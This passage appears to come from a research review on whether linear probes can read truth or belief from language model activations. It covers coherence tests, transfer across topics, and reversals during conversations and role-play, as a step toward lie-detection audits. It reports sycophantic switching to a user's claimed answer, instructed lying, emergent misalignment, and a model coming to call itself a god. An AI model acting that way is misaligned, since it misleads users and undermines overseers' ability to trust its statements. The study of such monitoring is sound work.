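A probe trained with only the incoherence term could output 0.5 for everything without penalty, and one trained with only the indecision term could output 0 for everything. Together, the terms favour confident, opposite answers, which suits settled questions but not open ones. For example, a reading of 0.5 for each side of a coin toss is coherent, but it receives the same penalty as the contradictory pair in the third row.

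The loss also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", because swapping every answer leaves the loss unchanged. For simplicity, Burns and colleagues scored each test set both ways and kept the higher accuracy, so their average of 71.2% depends partly on the labels. Logistic regression trained with labels on the same activations reached 83.7%. CCS accuracy varied less with the wording of the prompt than the accuracy of the models' own answers, with standard deviations of 3.2 and 6.1 percentage points.

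A low loss is weak evidence that the model is coherent, because training selected the probe for coherence. Other properties that reverse under negation, such as "most Westerners believe this", would also give a low loss. And if each activation has more numbers than there are training statements, a linear probe can usually fit almost any coherent pattern of yes and no answers. The method also subtracts averages to remove the difference between "Yes" and "No". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the method then assumes the most prominent remaining difference is knowledge, when it may be something else.

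A useful test therefore has to check relations that the probe did not learn in training. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested the probes of Azaria and Mitchell and of Burns and colleagues, and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. The short version, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, gives the model as LLaMA 30b. They argue that a truth reading has to reverse when "not" is added to a sentence. Training on pairs that end in "Yes" and "No" doesn't guarantee this reversal, because "not" inside a sentence is a different grammatical form from "No" at the end.

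*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) argues that a probe has failed to reveal a belief if its truth values are incoherent. The model may have no coherent truth values, or the probe may have missed them.

### Do truth directions hold across negation, "and" and "or"?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tried to separate these explanations by varying the model and the probe. They used eight Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and four kinds of probe: mean difference, logistic regression, a support vector machine and a small neural network. For each of six topics, including cities, animals and Spanish vocabulary, they trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negations of those statements. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5, the score expected from guessing.

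| Model | Topics on which probes generalised to negation |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

The choice of probe made little difference from Llama-2-13B-chat upwards. Bao and colleagues conclude, contrary to Levinstein and Herrmann, that the inconsistency lies in the weaker models, and that simple probes find a consistent truth direction when a model has one.

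Their results also fit the two-direction account in *Truth is Universal*. A probe trained only on affirmative statements would fail in a weaker model if the polarity-sensitive component were large, even if the model also had a general truth direction. More capable models might have a smaller polarity-sensitive component. Training probes on both affirmative and negated statements in the smallest models would help distinguish a missing truth direction from a badly fitted probe.

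The success criterion is also much weaker than coherence. AUROC only measures ranking within the negated statements. Suppose a probe gives every true negated statement 0.9 and every false one 0.7. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but it labels both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" true.

Bao and colleagues trained probes on all the single statements and tested them on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, all four probes scored above 0.5 on every topic, with "and" notably easier than "or" for animals, chemical elements and Spanish vocabulary. Larger models again did better. But a probe can pass this test without combining the truth values of the two statements. If each statement in a pair is true half the time, independently of the other, a probe that responds only to the second statement scores about 0.83 on both "and" and "or".

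They also checked whether the probes were creating the pattern themselves. On statements about animals, all four probes scored 1.0 with the trained weights of Llama-3.1-8B, but between 0.50 and 0.58 when they replaced the weights with random numbers. The separation therefore comes from the model's training, though it may not be based on truth.

Probes trained on these simple statements carried over to question answering. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, they ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than probes trained on MMLU itself. Worked examples in the prompt generally helped, and it made little difference if some of them were wrong. The probes also worked, to varying degrees, on questions about a supplied passage and on summaries of news articles.

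In a practical trial, Llama-3.1-8B generated 20 answers to each trivia question, and 55.29% of them were correct. The support vector machine labelled 80.26% of the answers true, and 64.06% of those were correct. These figures imply that keeping only the answers labelled true would retain about 93% of the correct answers and about 65% of the wrong ones. A user would see fewer errors, but more than a third of the accepted answers would still be wrong.

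### Measuring how far readings are from coherent

Ranking scores don't measure how badly a set of readings violates the rules. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, define incoherence as the distance from the given probabilities to the nearest coherent set. If a statement reads 0.9 and its negation 0.4, the nearest coherent pair under squared distance is 0.75 and 0.25. Each number moves by 0.15, and twice the sum of the squares is 0.09, the same as the first term of the CCS loss. That term is thus a special case of their measure, up to a factor of two.

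Hess and Levine also use a distance that weighs errors differently. It is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how surprising outcomes would be to someone using the wrong probabilities. The pair 0.5 and 0.6 adds up to 1.1, as does the pair 0.95 and 0.15, but the second pair scores nearly three times as high. A gap of 0.1 raises the score more near certainty, where moving from 0.95 to 0.85 triples the stated chance of being wrong.

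Their measure also extends to larger sets. They propose training one probe per layer, giving each probe several phrasings of several linked statements, and measuring the distance from the full set of readings to the nearest coherent set. To be coherent, the readings would also have to satisfy the rules for "and" and "or". The proposal is based on the hypothesis that a model's beliefs, if it has any, come from a bundle of internal heuristics that sometimes conflict, and that each probe picks up one of them. A small distance would mean that the heuristics mostly agree, and one might then say that the model has beliefs about the statements. A large distance could mean that the model has no beliefs about them or that the probes found the wrong heuristics.

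This allows coherent uncertainty, since probes that all give 0.5 for a coin toss agree perfectly. Training would still need a term that discourages indecision. Hess and Levine say it is unclear what should replace the CCS term when there are more than two readings.

### Coherence in what models answer

Researchers have measured coherence in much more detail on models' answers. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, studied Jev, a "typed-decision" model that answers a yes-no or multiple-choice question with probabilities instead of text. They compared it with Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model from August 2026. Their 160 items were pairs of sentences to classify as entailment, neutral or contradiction, and medical research questions with three possible conclusions. For each item they asked ten questions: whether each label applied, whether it did not, whether one of the other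 two applied, and which of the three was right.

Qwen's probabilities came from two sources, the probability of "yes" or "no" as the next token and percentages the model wrote out. The sum of the probabilities for a label and its negation differed from one by an average of 0.064 for Jev, 0.293 for Qwen's next-token probabilities and 0.122 for its written percentages. Jev's small variation between identical requests would account for only 0.013.

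| Other checks | Jev | Qwen, next token |
|---|---|---|
| Average sum for the three labels (should be 1) | 1.14 | 0.71 |
| Average gap between "not X" and "Y or Z" | 0.060 | 0.106 |
| Average gap between yes-no and multiple-choice probabilities | 0.091 | 0.131 |

Qwen's two readouts also erred in opposite directions. Its next-token probabilities rejected both a label and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs and accepted both in only four. Its written probabilities accepted both in 47 pairs and rejected both in ten. Li and colleagues conclude that the incoherence comes partly from the readout rather than the model's underlying judgement. A probe is also a readout, so incoherence in its results may partly come from the probe.

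Confidence did not explain Jev's advantage, because the advantage remained on pairs where the two systems gave similar probabilities to the plain label. On those pairs, Jev's gap was 0.028 and Qwen's next-token gap was 0.257. The study tested only one version of Jev and one language model with its reasoning mode off. Li and colleagues also cite another 2026 study in which GPT-5 satisfied the negation rule almost perfectly.

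An earlier paper, *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024), had predicted on mathematical grounds that language models would be open to Dutch books. Andrews and Sarkar tested this on 15 models. Their sample included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it came much closer to the strongest systems of 2026 than the probe studies did. They gave each model 60 days of returns for an unnamed share and asked, in separate sessions, for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events on the next trading day.

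The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding could explain at most 0.00005. Accuracy varied far less, with mean squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216, although more coherent models tended to be more accurate. These profits are on a different scale from Li and colleagues' gaps. A negation gap of 0.064 allows a profit of 0.032 per unit, because the bettor must split the stake between two tickets.

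The remaining experiments used GPT-OSS-120B. It gave identical answers across five repeats 95% of the time, so its incoherence was not random. The incoherence rose when the questions linked two shares or several days, and irrelevant remarks could increase it about tenfold. One of the most damaging remarks came from a user who admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. When the model saw all 14 questions at once, its incoherence fell almost to zero, so it could evidently produce coherent numbers but didn't do so reliably when asked one question at a time.

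The method also works when the correct answers are not yet known. Andrews and Sarkar asked about returns on a single day two, five and ten years ahead, and found average profits of 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077. These profits show that the forecasts are incoherent, even though nobody can score their accuracy yet.

### What the same test would need on probe readings

No published study appears to have run a full set of such checks on probe readings. *Truth-value judgment in language models* comes closest in purpose. It probes a hypothesis placed after premises that are either affirmed or negated. Bao and colleagues cover more logical relations, but they report how well probes rank statements, not how inconsistent the readings for linked statements are.

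A full test would need statements whose logical relations are certain. Comparisons of whole numbers would work because exactly one of "larger than", "smaller than" and "equal to" is true of any two numbers. Each comparison could be stated plainly, with "not", and as the other two comparisons joined by "or". A three-way probe would also allow a test on "neither" statements, by comparing the probability that a statement is true with the probability that its negation is false.

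The researchers would also have to convert the probe's scores into probabilities using one calibration for all kinds of sentence. Calibrating plain and negated statements separately could remove a bias towards "true" that the test should detect. They would also need to train the probes on some relations and test them on others, since training on every relation in the test would bring back the problem with CCS.

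To separate the probe's errors from the model's, the researchers would have to retrain the probe on different samples of statements and compare layers. Asking Jev the same question twice gives a measure of noise, but running the same text through a model twice normally gives the same activations. A gap that persisted across many accurate probes would more plausibly come from the model. The probes need to be accurate because a system can pass consistency checks without conveying any information. Li and colleagues note that a system that always gives 1/3 to a single label and 2/3 to its complement would pass all of their checks.

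### Should language models be coherent at all?

All these measures treat incoherence as a fault. Hofweber and colleagues consider two reasons to doubt this for a model trained only to predict text. The first is that internet text contradicts itself, so a model that captures it well might be expected to contradict itself too, whereas people learn from a world that contains no contradictions. The second is that a language model assigns probabilities to the next token, not to propositions, so it is unclear what the coherence rules would apply to.

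Hofweber and colleagues suggest deriving a model's degree of belief in a proposition from its token probabilities by asking whether the statement is true and comparing the total probability of affirmative replies with that of negative ones. If affirmative replies get 0.6, negative replies get 0.2, and evasive replies get the rest, the degree of belief is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Their simplified version counts only "yes" and "no", which is close to the next-token readout that Li and colleagues used. On this definition, Qwen's gap of 0.293 would be incoherence in its degrees of belief, even though its written probabilities are less than half as incoherent. Hofweber and colleagues also accept that their definition would fail for a model that lies, which is one of the cases where an auditor would want a probe.

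They concede the point about contradictory text for models trained only to predict it, but argue that training for truthfulness changes the standard. They rely on a 1998 proof by the philosopher James Joyce. For the earlier readings of 0.9 and 0.4, the squared errors add up to 0.17 if the statement is true and 1.17 if it is false. For the coherent pair 0.75 and 0.25, the totals are 0.125 and 1.125. The coherent pair is closer to the truth in both cases, and Joyce showed that every incoherent set has a coherent alternative that is closer in every case. A system that aims at accuracy therefore has a reason to be coherent.

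It is less certain whether current training gives a model that aim. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human raters reward what they believe to be true, which is not always what is true. They also point out that when a fine-tuned model contradicts itself, it may be failing to be coherent or succeeding at reproducing its training text. To tell these explanations apart, they propose training models from scratch on text with a controlled amount of contradiction. They report that in related experiments, a model's probabilities tracked how incoherent its training data was. They think this largely supports the view that norms of rationality affect models, but a model that only imitates its data should produce the same result.

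Bao and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of four models before and after fine-tuning. In three of them, probes generalised to negation on the same number of topics in both versions, and in the fourth the number rose from five to six. Fine-tuning made little difference to this aspect of coherence, although developers fine-tune models for many purposes besides truthfulness.

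## Does the truth signal survive a change of topic, context or role?

An audit needs a probe that works across subjects, which is Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity criterion. The probe must also keep detecting truth at the end of a long conversation and when the model plays a character. Suppose a probe scores "This drug is safe in pregnancy" at 0.9 with no preceding context and at 0.3 after a conversation about the drug. An auditor can't tell from the scores alone whether the model's truth assignment changed or the probe stopped measuring truth in the second setting.

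To measure transfer, researchers train a probe on one domain, test it on another, and compare its AUROC with that of a probe trained on the second domain. They also train a separate probe on each domain and compute the cosine of the angle between the two probes' directions, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular.

### One truth direction or many?

Marks and Tegmark's early results suggested a shared truth direction that is clearer in larger models, but the statements they tested were short, uniform and easy to label.

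Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, got a quite different result with more varied material. They had three small models answer questions from seven datasets and used another language model to mark the answers. They trained linear probes on the activation at the end of each answer to predict whether the answer was correct. In Qwen 2.5 7B, probes transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions but mostly failed to transfer between those sets and questions on biology or arithmetic. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, though the probes for two of the general-knowledge sets, TriviaQA and NQ, had a similarity above 0.7.

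Training on more varied data did not fix this. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on a seventh, it did substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh. Neither a weighted sum of the six separate probes nor a classifier built from 16 small networks matched the probe trained on the seventh. A probe trained on all seven datasets came close to the probes trained on each dataset alone, but an auditor often has no labels for the domain under test.

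They also tried to make probes safer on unfamiliar domains by adjusting the threshold for accepting an answer, aiming to accept at most 30% of wrong answers.

| Method | Wrong answers accepted, average | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Correct answers accepted, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain probe | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Conformal prediction | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Conformal prediction for several tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

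The plain probe was near the target on average, but in the worst fifth of tests it accepted at least 69% of the wrong answers. The most cautious method stayed below the target in most tests, but it rejected about three-quarters of the correct answers.

The word "orthogonal" in the title overstates these results. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, whereas two random directions in Qwen's 3,584-dimensional activation space would rarely have a cosine above 0.05 or below -0.05. The probes were also trained to predict correctness, which is a different task from Marks and Tegmark's. A model can give a wrong answer without any internal sign that it is false, so these probes may instead learn signs of likely error, such as an unfamiliar name in a trivia question or a long calculation in arithmetic. Those signs would have different directions even if the model had a single direction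 for truth.

*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports a similar pattern in five models of up to 8 billion parameters. The cosine similarities between its directions for science questions, biology questions and common misconceptions never exceeded 0.31, and most were within 0.17 of zero. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the larger models, had the most clearly separated directions, so there was no sign that the directions converge as models get larger within this range.

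### Directions of different generality

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that both pictures can be correct because a model has truth directions at every level of generality, and a probe trained on a single domain picks up a mixture of them. A probe may transfer poorly because training on one domain failed to find a shared direction, even though one exists. Directions that work in only one domain may also exist when a probe transfers well.

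They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They count "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, although Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad would class a claim about fiction as neither true nor false. Probes trained on any one kind scored above 0.95 on that kind and transferred well to the other four. The shared signal therefore covers both truth within a story and truth about the world, which is a problem for an auditor who wants to separate the two.

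Transfer failed on two further datasets, where the probes' AUROC was only about 0.55. For the first, the researchers asked the model exam questions in science and mathematics, then asked again after the user had claimed expertise and named an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a sycophantic lie. This assumes the model still believed its original answer. But a user's claimed expertise, such as a doctorate, is some evidence that the user is right, so the model may have changed its view.

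Each example in the second dataset begins with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person, followed by a true or false statement. Ying and colleagues count the true statements as lies, because a true statement violates what the user expects. With those labels, a probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would score 0, and one that tracked compliance with the instruction would score 1. The probes scored 0.55, which means they tracked neither. A probe trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth, which is consistent with a partly reversed truth signal.

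A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that general truth directions exist. But a true statement counts as honest in one dataset and as a lie in another, so the probe can't be tracking literal truth in all of them and must also be using something that depends on the instruction.

They also explain that plain cosines can mislead because activations vary a lot along a few directions and very little along the rest. Two probes can therefore differ greatly in weights that hardly affect their scores. Suppose each activation has two numbers, with variances of 100 and 1. Probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a plain cosine of −0.8, so they look almost opposite. But the first number dominates both scores, so the probes rank statements in nearly the same order.

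The Mahalanobis cosine corrects for this by weighting each direction by how much the test data varies along it. In the example, where the two numbers vary independently, it is (100 − 9) / (100 + 9), or about 0.83. Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the plain cosine. In Azizian and colleagues' data, the plain cosine explained 35%.

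The 98% is less surprising given that the Mahalanobis cosine equals the ordinary correlation between two probes' scores on the test statements. One probe was trained on the test domain and is nearly perfect there, so the other will do well to the extent that its scores agree with the first probe's. An auditor can't use the measure to predict transfer to an unlabeled domain, because training a probe on that domain requires labels.

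To isolate directions of different generality, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a test involving insider trading. After removing the general directions and those shared by several domains, they still found directions that were accurate in one domain and close to chance in the others. Some of these may reflect how the statements were written rather than whether they were true, since Gemini-3-Pro generated most of the data and may have worded false statements in a characteristic way in each domain. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that such spurious features are possible.

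The general direction also did badly on Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along each direction and measured how the log probability of a correct answer changed relative to that of a wrong answer of the same type. Most domain-specific directions helped, with an average gain of 0.05, while the general direction reduced the difference by 0.07. These effects are small, and the test contained only factual questions, which suited the specific directions better. Still, the most general probe may be reading a blend of signals that the model never combines in this way.

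Post-training seems to weaken the link between sycophancy and other falsehoods. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of both the 70B and 8B Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Since people use the chat versions, an auditor looking for sycophancy would need examples of it in the probe's training data.

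### What a passage of text does to the direction

Even on a single topic, the truth direction can move when other text precedes the statement. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) told four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters to support or refute a statement, with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. For each statement, they subtracted the activation that led to the false response from the one that led to the true response, and called the difference a truth vector. They measured the angle between the vectors with and without the passage, and a ratio that exceeds 1 when the passage moves the activations for the true and false responses further apart.

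In early layers, the two vectors were almost at right angles. The angle between them shrank considerably in the middle layers, though never to zero, then either levelled off or grew again. In the final layer, the ratio ranged from 0.85 to 1.34. For Llama-3.1-8B, the passage significantly increased the separation on seven of eight datasets, but results for the other models were mixed.

Passages that contradicted what a model had learned rotated the vector more than passages that agreed with it. In Llama's final layer, contradictory passages rotated it 13 to 22 degrees more than irrelevant or meaningless text. With descriptions of companies, however, the irrelevant text rotated it 3 to 11 degrees more than the relevant passage. A large rotation therefore doesn't show that the model has incorporated the passage's claims.

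The angle and the ratio would also be the same if every label were wrong, because changing a statement's label from true to false reverses both of its vectors. On their own, these measurements therefore can't distinguish a representation of truth from a representation of the instruction to support or refute. Adarsh and colleagues do report separate evidence, including that steering along these vectors reliably flips the models' outputs. Probes can also still work despite rotation, as Bao and colleagues' did, to varying degrees, on questions about a supplied passage.

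### What a conversation does

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether a fixed linear probe could still tell factual answers from non-factual ones as a conversation went on. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They paired yes-no questions with both possible answers and trained the probe on the activation at "Yes" or "No". At each stage of a conversation, they measured the margin, which is the factual answer's score minus the non-factual answer's, summed over the questions. A negative margin means that the probe scores the non-factual answers higher overall.

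They began with an "opposite day" prompt, followed by two questions with wrong answers. After these exchanges, the margin on new science questions was negative. The probe had apparently learned which answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the factual one. So they added opposite-day examples to the training data, and the probe then had to use a direction that worked with and without the instruction.

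This improved probe still reversed in longer conversations. One was a published dialogue about whether the model is conscious, and in the other the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The probe continued to separate factual from non-factual answers to general questions, but its margin became negative for questions on the topic of the conversation. The model's answers changed in the same way:

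| Questions | Correct answers, empty prompt | Correct answers after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% (both conversations) |
| The model's consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

A test of whether the probe agrees with the model's answers would probably have missed this, because the two changed together. The chakra result is more convincing than the qualia result, because "Do you experience qualia?" has no agreed answer, so a probe can hardly be wrong about it.

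Several variations suggest the model's role mattered more than the content. Replaying a conversation written by another model had much the same effect as a conversation with Gemma itself. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Science-fiction stories changed the readings much less, even one about a language model gaining consciousness. After the chakra conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies moved the readings much of the way back, but the margin stayed negative.

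The direction's effect on behaviour could also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues found a related direction, just before the answer, and intervening along it biased the model towards "Yes" in an empty prompt. After the chakra conversation, the same intervention biased the model towards "No". After the consciousness conversation, it still biased the model towards "Yes", so a direction that works in one long context may not work in another.

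They also tested contrast-consistent search, which relies on coherence alone. Many of the runs that classified at least 90% of general questions correctly in an empty prompt did worse than chance on the same questions after a conversation. In this test, the method was less robust than a probe trained with labels.

### What unfamiliar wording does

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, changed the wording of the questions, which the studies of conversation leave unchanged. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences into the word order of Yoda in *Star Wars*, translated them into French and Spanish, and negated them. They estimated how far each version departed from the training data from its perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model.

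Haller and colleagues also retrained the probes on each altered version of the text. A probe trained on clean text may fail on misspelled text only because it has the wrong direction, but if a probe trained on misspelled text also fails, the activations it uses no longer separate true from false as clearly. This second kind of failure appeared across ten models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, retrained probes for simple facts started with an AUROC of at least 0.96, which fell as the wording became less familiar. The model's own true-or-false judgements of the same facts worsened even faster.

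Negation was an exception, because retrained probes did as well on negated statements as on the originals. Haller and colleagues conclude that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann reported came from the trained probe, not the model's representation. Translation, by contrast, reduced accuracy sharply without making the text less probable under the model.

Some of the decline may have simpler causes. A typo in a city's name can remove the information needed to judge the claim, and automatic translation can change a sentence's meaning. The probes also read only the last token, so moving a clause to the end of a sentence may shift the truth signal to a token they ignore. Haller and colleagues accept that some of their alterations are unnatural, and say that reliable paraphrases in less common language would be a better test but are hard to produce automatically.

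Larger models were not clearly more robust in these studies. In the comparison of Llama 3.1 models, the 70-billion-parameter version lost the most separation with one type of probe, although its stated judgements were slightly more robust than those of smaller versions. Lampinen and colleagues saw strong reversals in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, weaker ones in the 12-billion version and little change in the 4-billion version. The smallest model may have changed little because it was worse at following the conversation. None of these experiments used a model above 70 billion parameters, so they don't show what happens in the much larger systems of 2026.

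### What the probe reads when a model plays a character

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* examines roles with a more controlled set of claims. The researchers chose ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five generic types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they collected falsehoods the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and matched them with falsehoods the character would have rejected. All the claims are false today, so a difference between the two sets reflects the character's view rather than the facts.

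When instructed to play a character, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as that person every time, but the truth probe still placed the character's false beliefs closer to other falsehoods than to truths. The role did affect the scores, which fell less for falsehoods the character believed than for those the character would have rejected. This happened with all 15 characters, whether the researchers used an instruction or fine-tuned the model on 300 answers in character.

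They also trained a second probe to separate the two sets of falsehoods. They interpret its direction as the character's endorsement, and it was nearly orthogonal to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). The model therefore seems to represent whether a statement is true separately from whether the character would agree with it. However, Ying and colleagues' work shows that a plain cosine near zero doesn't guarantee that two probes' scores are unrelated. The truth scores did shift with endorsement, so a truth score taken while the model is in character may reflect both truth and endorsement.

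Two other kinds of training changed the truth signal more than ordinary fine-tuning did. Open Character Training teaches a model from a written account of the character's voice and worldview, and then from its own reflections in character. Emergent misalignment is a broad turn towards harmful behaviour after training on narrow harmful data, here bad medical advice. The researchers scaled truth scores so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. On Llama, ordinary fine-tuning raised the scores of the characters' false beliefs by only 0.05, while emergent misalignment raised those of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. Open Character Training was in between, raising the scores of false beliefs by 0.20 more than those of the matched falsehoods.

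To test whether the model's behaviour followed the truth signal, the researchers inserted a false claim as if the model had said it, challenged it, and separately asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

| Training (Llama 3.3 70B) | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 56% | 82% |

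The last row covers different claims from the other two, so the comparison is rough. Within the fine-tuned characters, a statement's truth score also predicted whether the model would defend it. The defense rate rose from about 7% for statements scoring one standard deviation below average to 27% for those one standard deviation above. This relationship is real but too weak to support a verdict on any single statement.

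These findings are hard to reconcile with Lampinen and colleagues' results, in which a role completely reversed the readings. Their conversations contained repeated claims by the model, rather than just a single instruction describing a character. They also read the activation at "Yes" or "No", where the truth signal may be harder to separate from the answer the model is likely to give. Training on opposite-day examples removes one form of that confusion but might leave others. The models and topics also differed, and no study has run both designs on the same model.

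### A broken probe or a changed truth assignment?

An auditor can learn something about a probe by testing it on just two statements that the new setting should not affect. If the probe still labels "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" correctly at the end of the chakra conversation, it has not failed altogether. Lampinen and colleagues used their general questions this way, but with many more of them. The check isn't conclusive, because a probe can remain accurate on general facts while failing on one topic.

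Retraining the probe gives a stronger test only if the auditor trains it on unrelated control statements within the new setting, then applies it to the disputed statements. If a conversation has reversed the model's truth values for all chakra statements, a probe retrained on those statements with factual labels will reverse its weights and score perfectly again. The reversal will then look like only a rotation of the truth direction.

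Combined with follow-up questions, the two checks separate three cases in principle:

| What has changed | Old probe on control statements | Probe retrained on controls, reading disputed statements | Follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direction has moved | Fails | Gives the original labels | Answers as before |
| The truth signal has faded | Fails | Close to guessing, on new controls too | More errors on all topics |
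| The truth assignment has changed | Works | Gives new labels | Reasons from the new labels |

Real cases can be mixed. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* comes closest to this design. For each fine-tuned model, it retrained the probe on neutral facts, used it to score the character's beliefs, and tested the model's behaviour. After Open Character Training, the truth direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.40 with the original. Both the old and retrained probes gave the character's false beliefs higher scores than before, so that increase is unlikely to be an artefact of the old probe. Only the retrained probe gave lower scores to modern truths that the character would have rejected. The model also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before, which supports the retrained probe's result.

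In the same paper, a probe trained on plain text still scored 0.92 on layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B when the statements were formatted as chat messages, but it dropped to chance between layers 24 and 30. The statements were of the same kind and only the format had changed, so an auditor relying on one of those layers could have mistaken a formatting effect for a loss of knowledge.

Telling a changed truth assignment from a role is harder. The model's weights don't change during a conversation, so deleting the text removes every effect, whether or not the model was playing a role. An auditor can learn more by challenging the claim without ending the role. The fine-tuned characters often withdrew a false belief while still speaking as Darwin or Curie, which suggests that the role and the truth assignment were separate. An auditor could make the same challenge after a conversation like the one about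 chakras, and also ask questions that don't mention the disputed claim but whose answers depend on it.

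## What do internal signals tell an auditor that the model's answers do not?

Probing a model takes more work than questioning it, because the auditor needs access to the model's activations, labelled statements to train the probe on, and a new probe for each model. The extra work is worthwhile only if the auditor can learn something from the probe that the model's answers and output probabilities don't show.

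Those probabilities contain more information than the answer does. Suppose an auditor asks whether a conclusion follows from some premises, and the model gives "YES" a raw score of 5 and "NO" a raw score of 2. The difference, 3, is the margin. If the model has to choose between the two words, it answers YES whenever the margin is above zero, so margins of 3 and 0.1 produce the same answer even though the first reflects much stronger support for YES.

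Researchers use several other output methods. P(True) asks the model whether an answer is true and records the probability it assigns to "true". Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies across sampled answers.

### Misconceptions and ordinary questions

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods with linear probes on TruthfulQA's misconception questions. The table gives AUROC scores for distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

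| Model | P(True) | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

The advantage nearly disappeared on ordinary questions. On sets of science questions, common-sense questions and factual claims, P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 in Qwen2-7B. An internal classifier that compared each activation with the average activations for correct and incorrect answers scored 0.91 to 0.97.

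Cho and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of error TruthfulQA provokes. The model confidently asserts the misconception, so its output probabilities reflect its confidence in the answer rather than whether the answer is correct. They therefore describe their finding as "centroid sufficiency, not internal superiority". Two averages are enough to separate correct from incorrect answers, but this does not show that internal signals are better in general.

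This explanation makes the probe's result hard for an auditor to interpret. If the output already reflects the model's belief, a probe that labels the misconception false must be detecting something else. That could be knowledge the model doesn't use in its answers, or the probe could have learned from its training labels to recognize popular misconceptions. Probes trained on TruthfulQA alone averaged only 0.39 to 0.66 on the three ordinary sets, which is consistent with the second possibility. But the direction also had some effect on the model's answers. Moving Qwen2-7B's activations from one end of it to the other lowered the error rate on TruthfulQA from 61% to 52%, while a random direction changed it by less than one percentage point.

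The paper rules out answer length and exact wording as explanations for the probe's score. A probe that used only answer length scored 0.54, and the full probe still scored 0.926 on unseen paraphrases. However, paraphrasing a misconception changes only its wording, so the probe may still rely on recognizing misconceptions. The probe was also trained on labelled answers, while the output methods were not. The size of the gap between them is uncertain too, because the paper gives Qwen2-7B's P(True) score on TruthfulQA as 0.64 in one comparison and 0.48 in another.

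### A badly set threshold

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a case where a model's internal activations seemed to hold much more information about whether a conclusion was valid than its answers did. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 sets of premises, each with a candidate conclusion. Half of the conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning, such as an added negation. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. Linear probes on its activations scored 0.964 on types of proof that were not in their training data.

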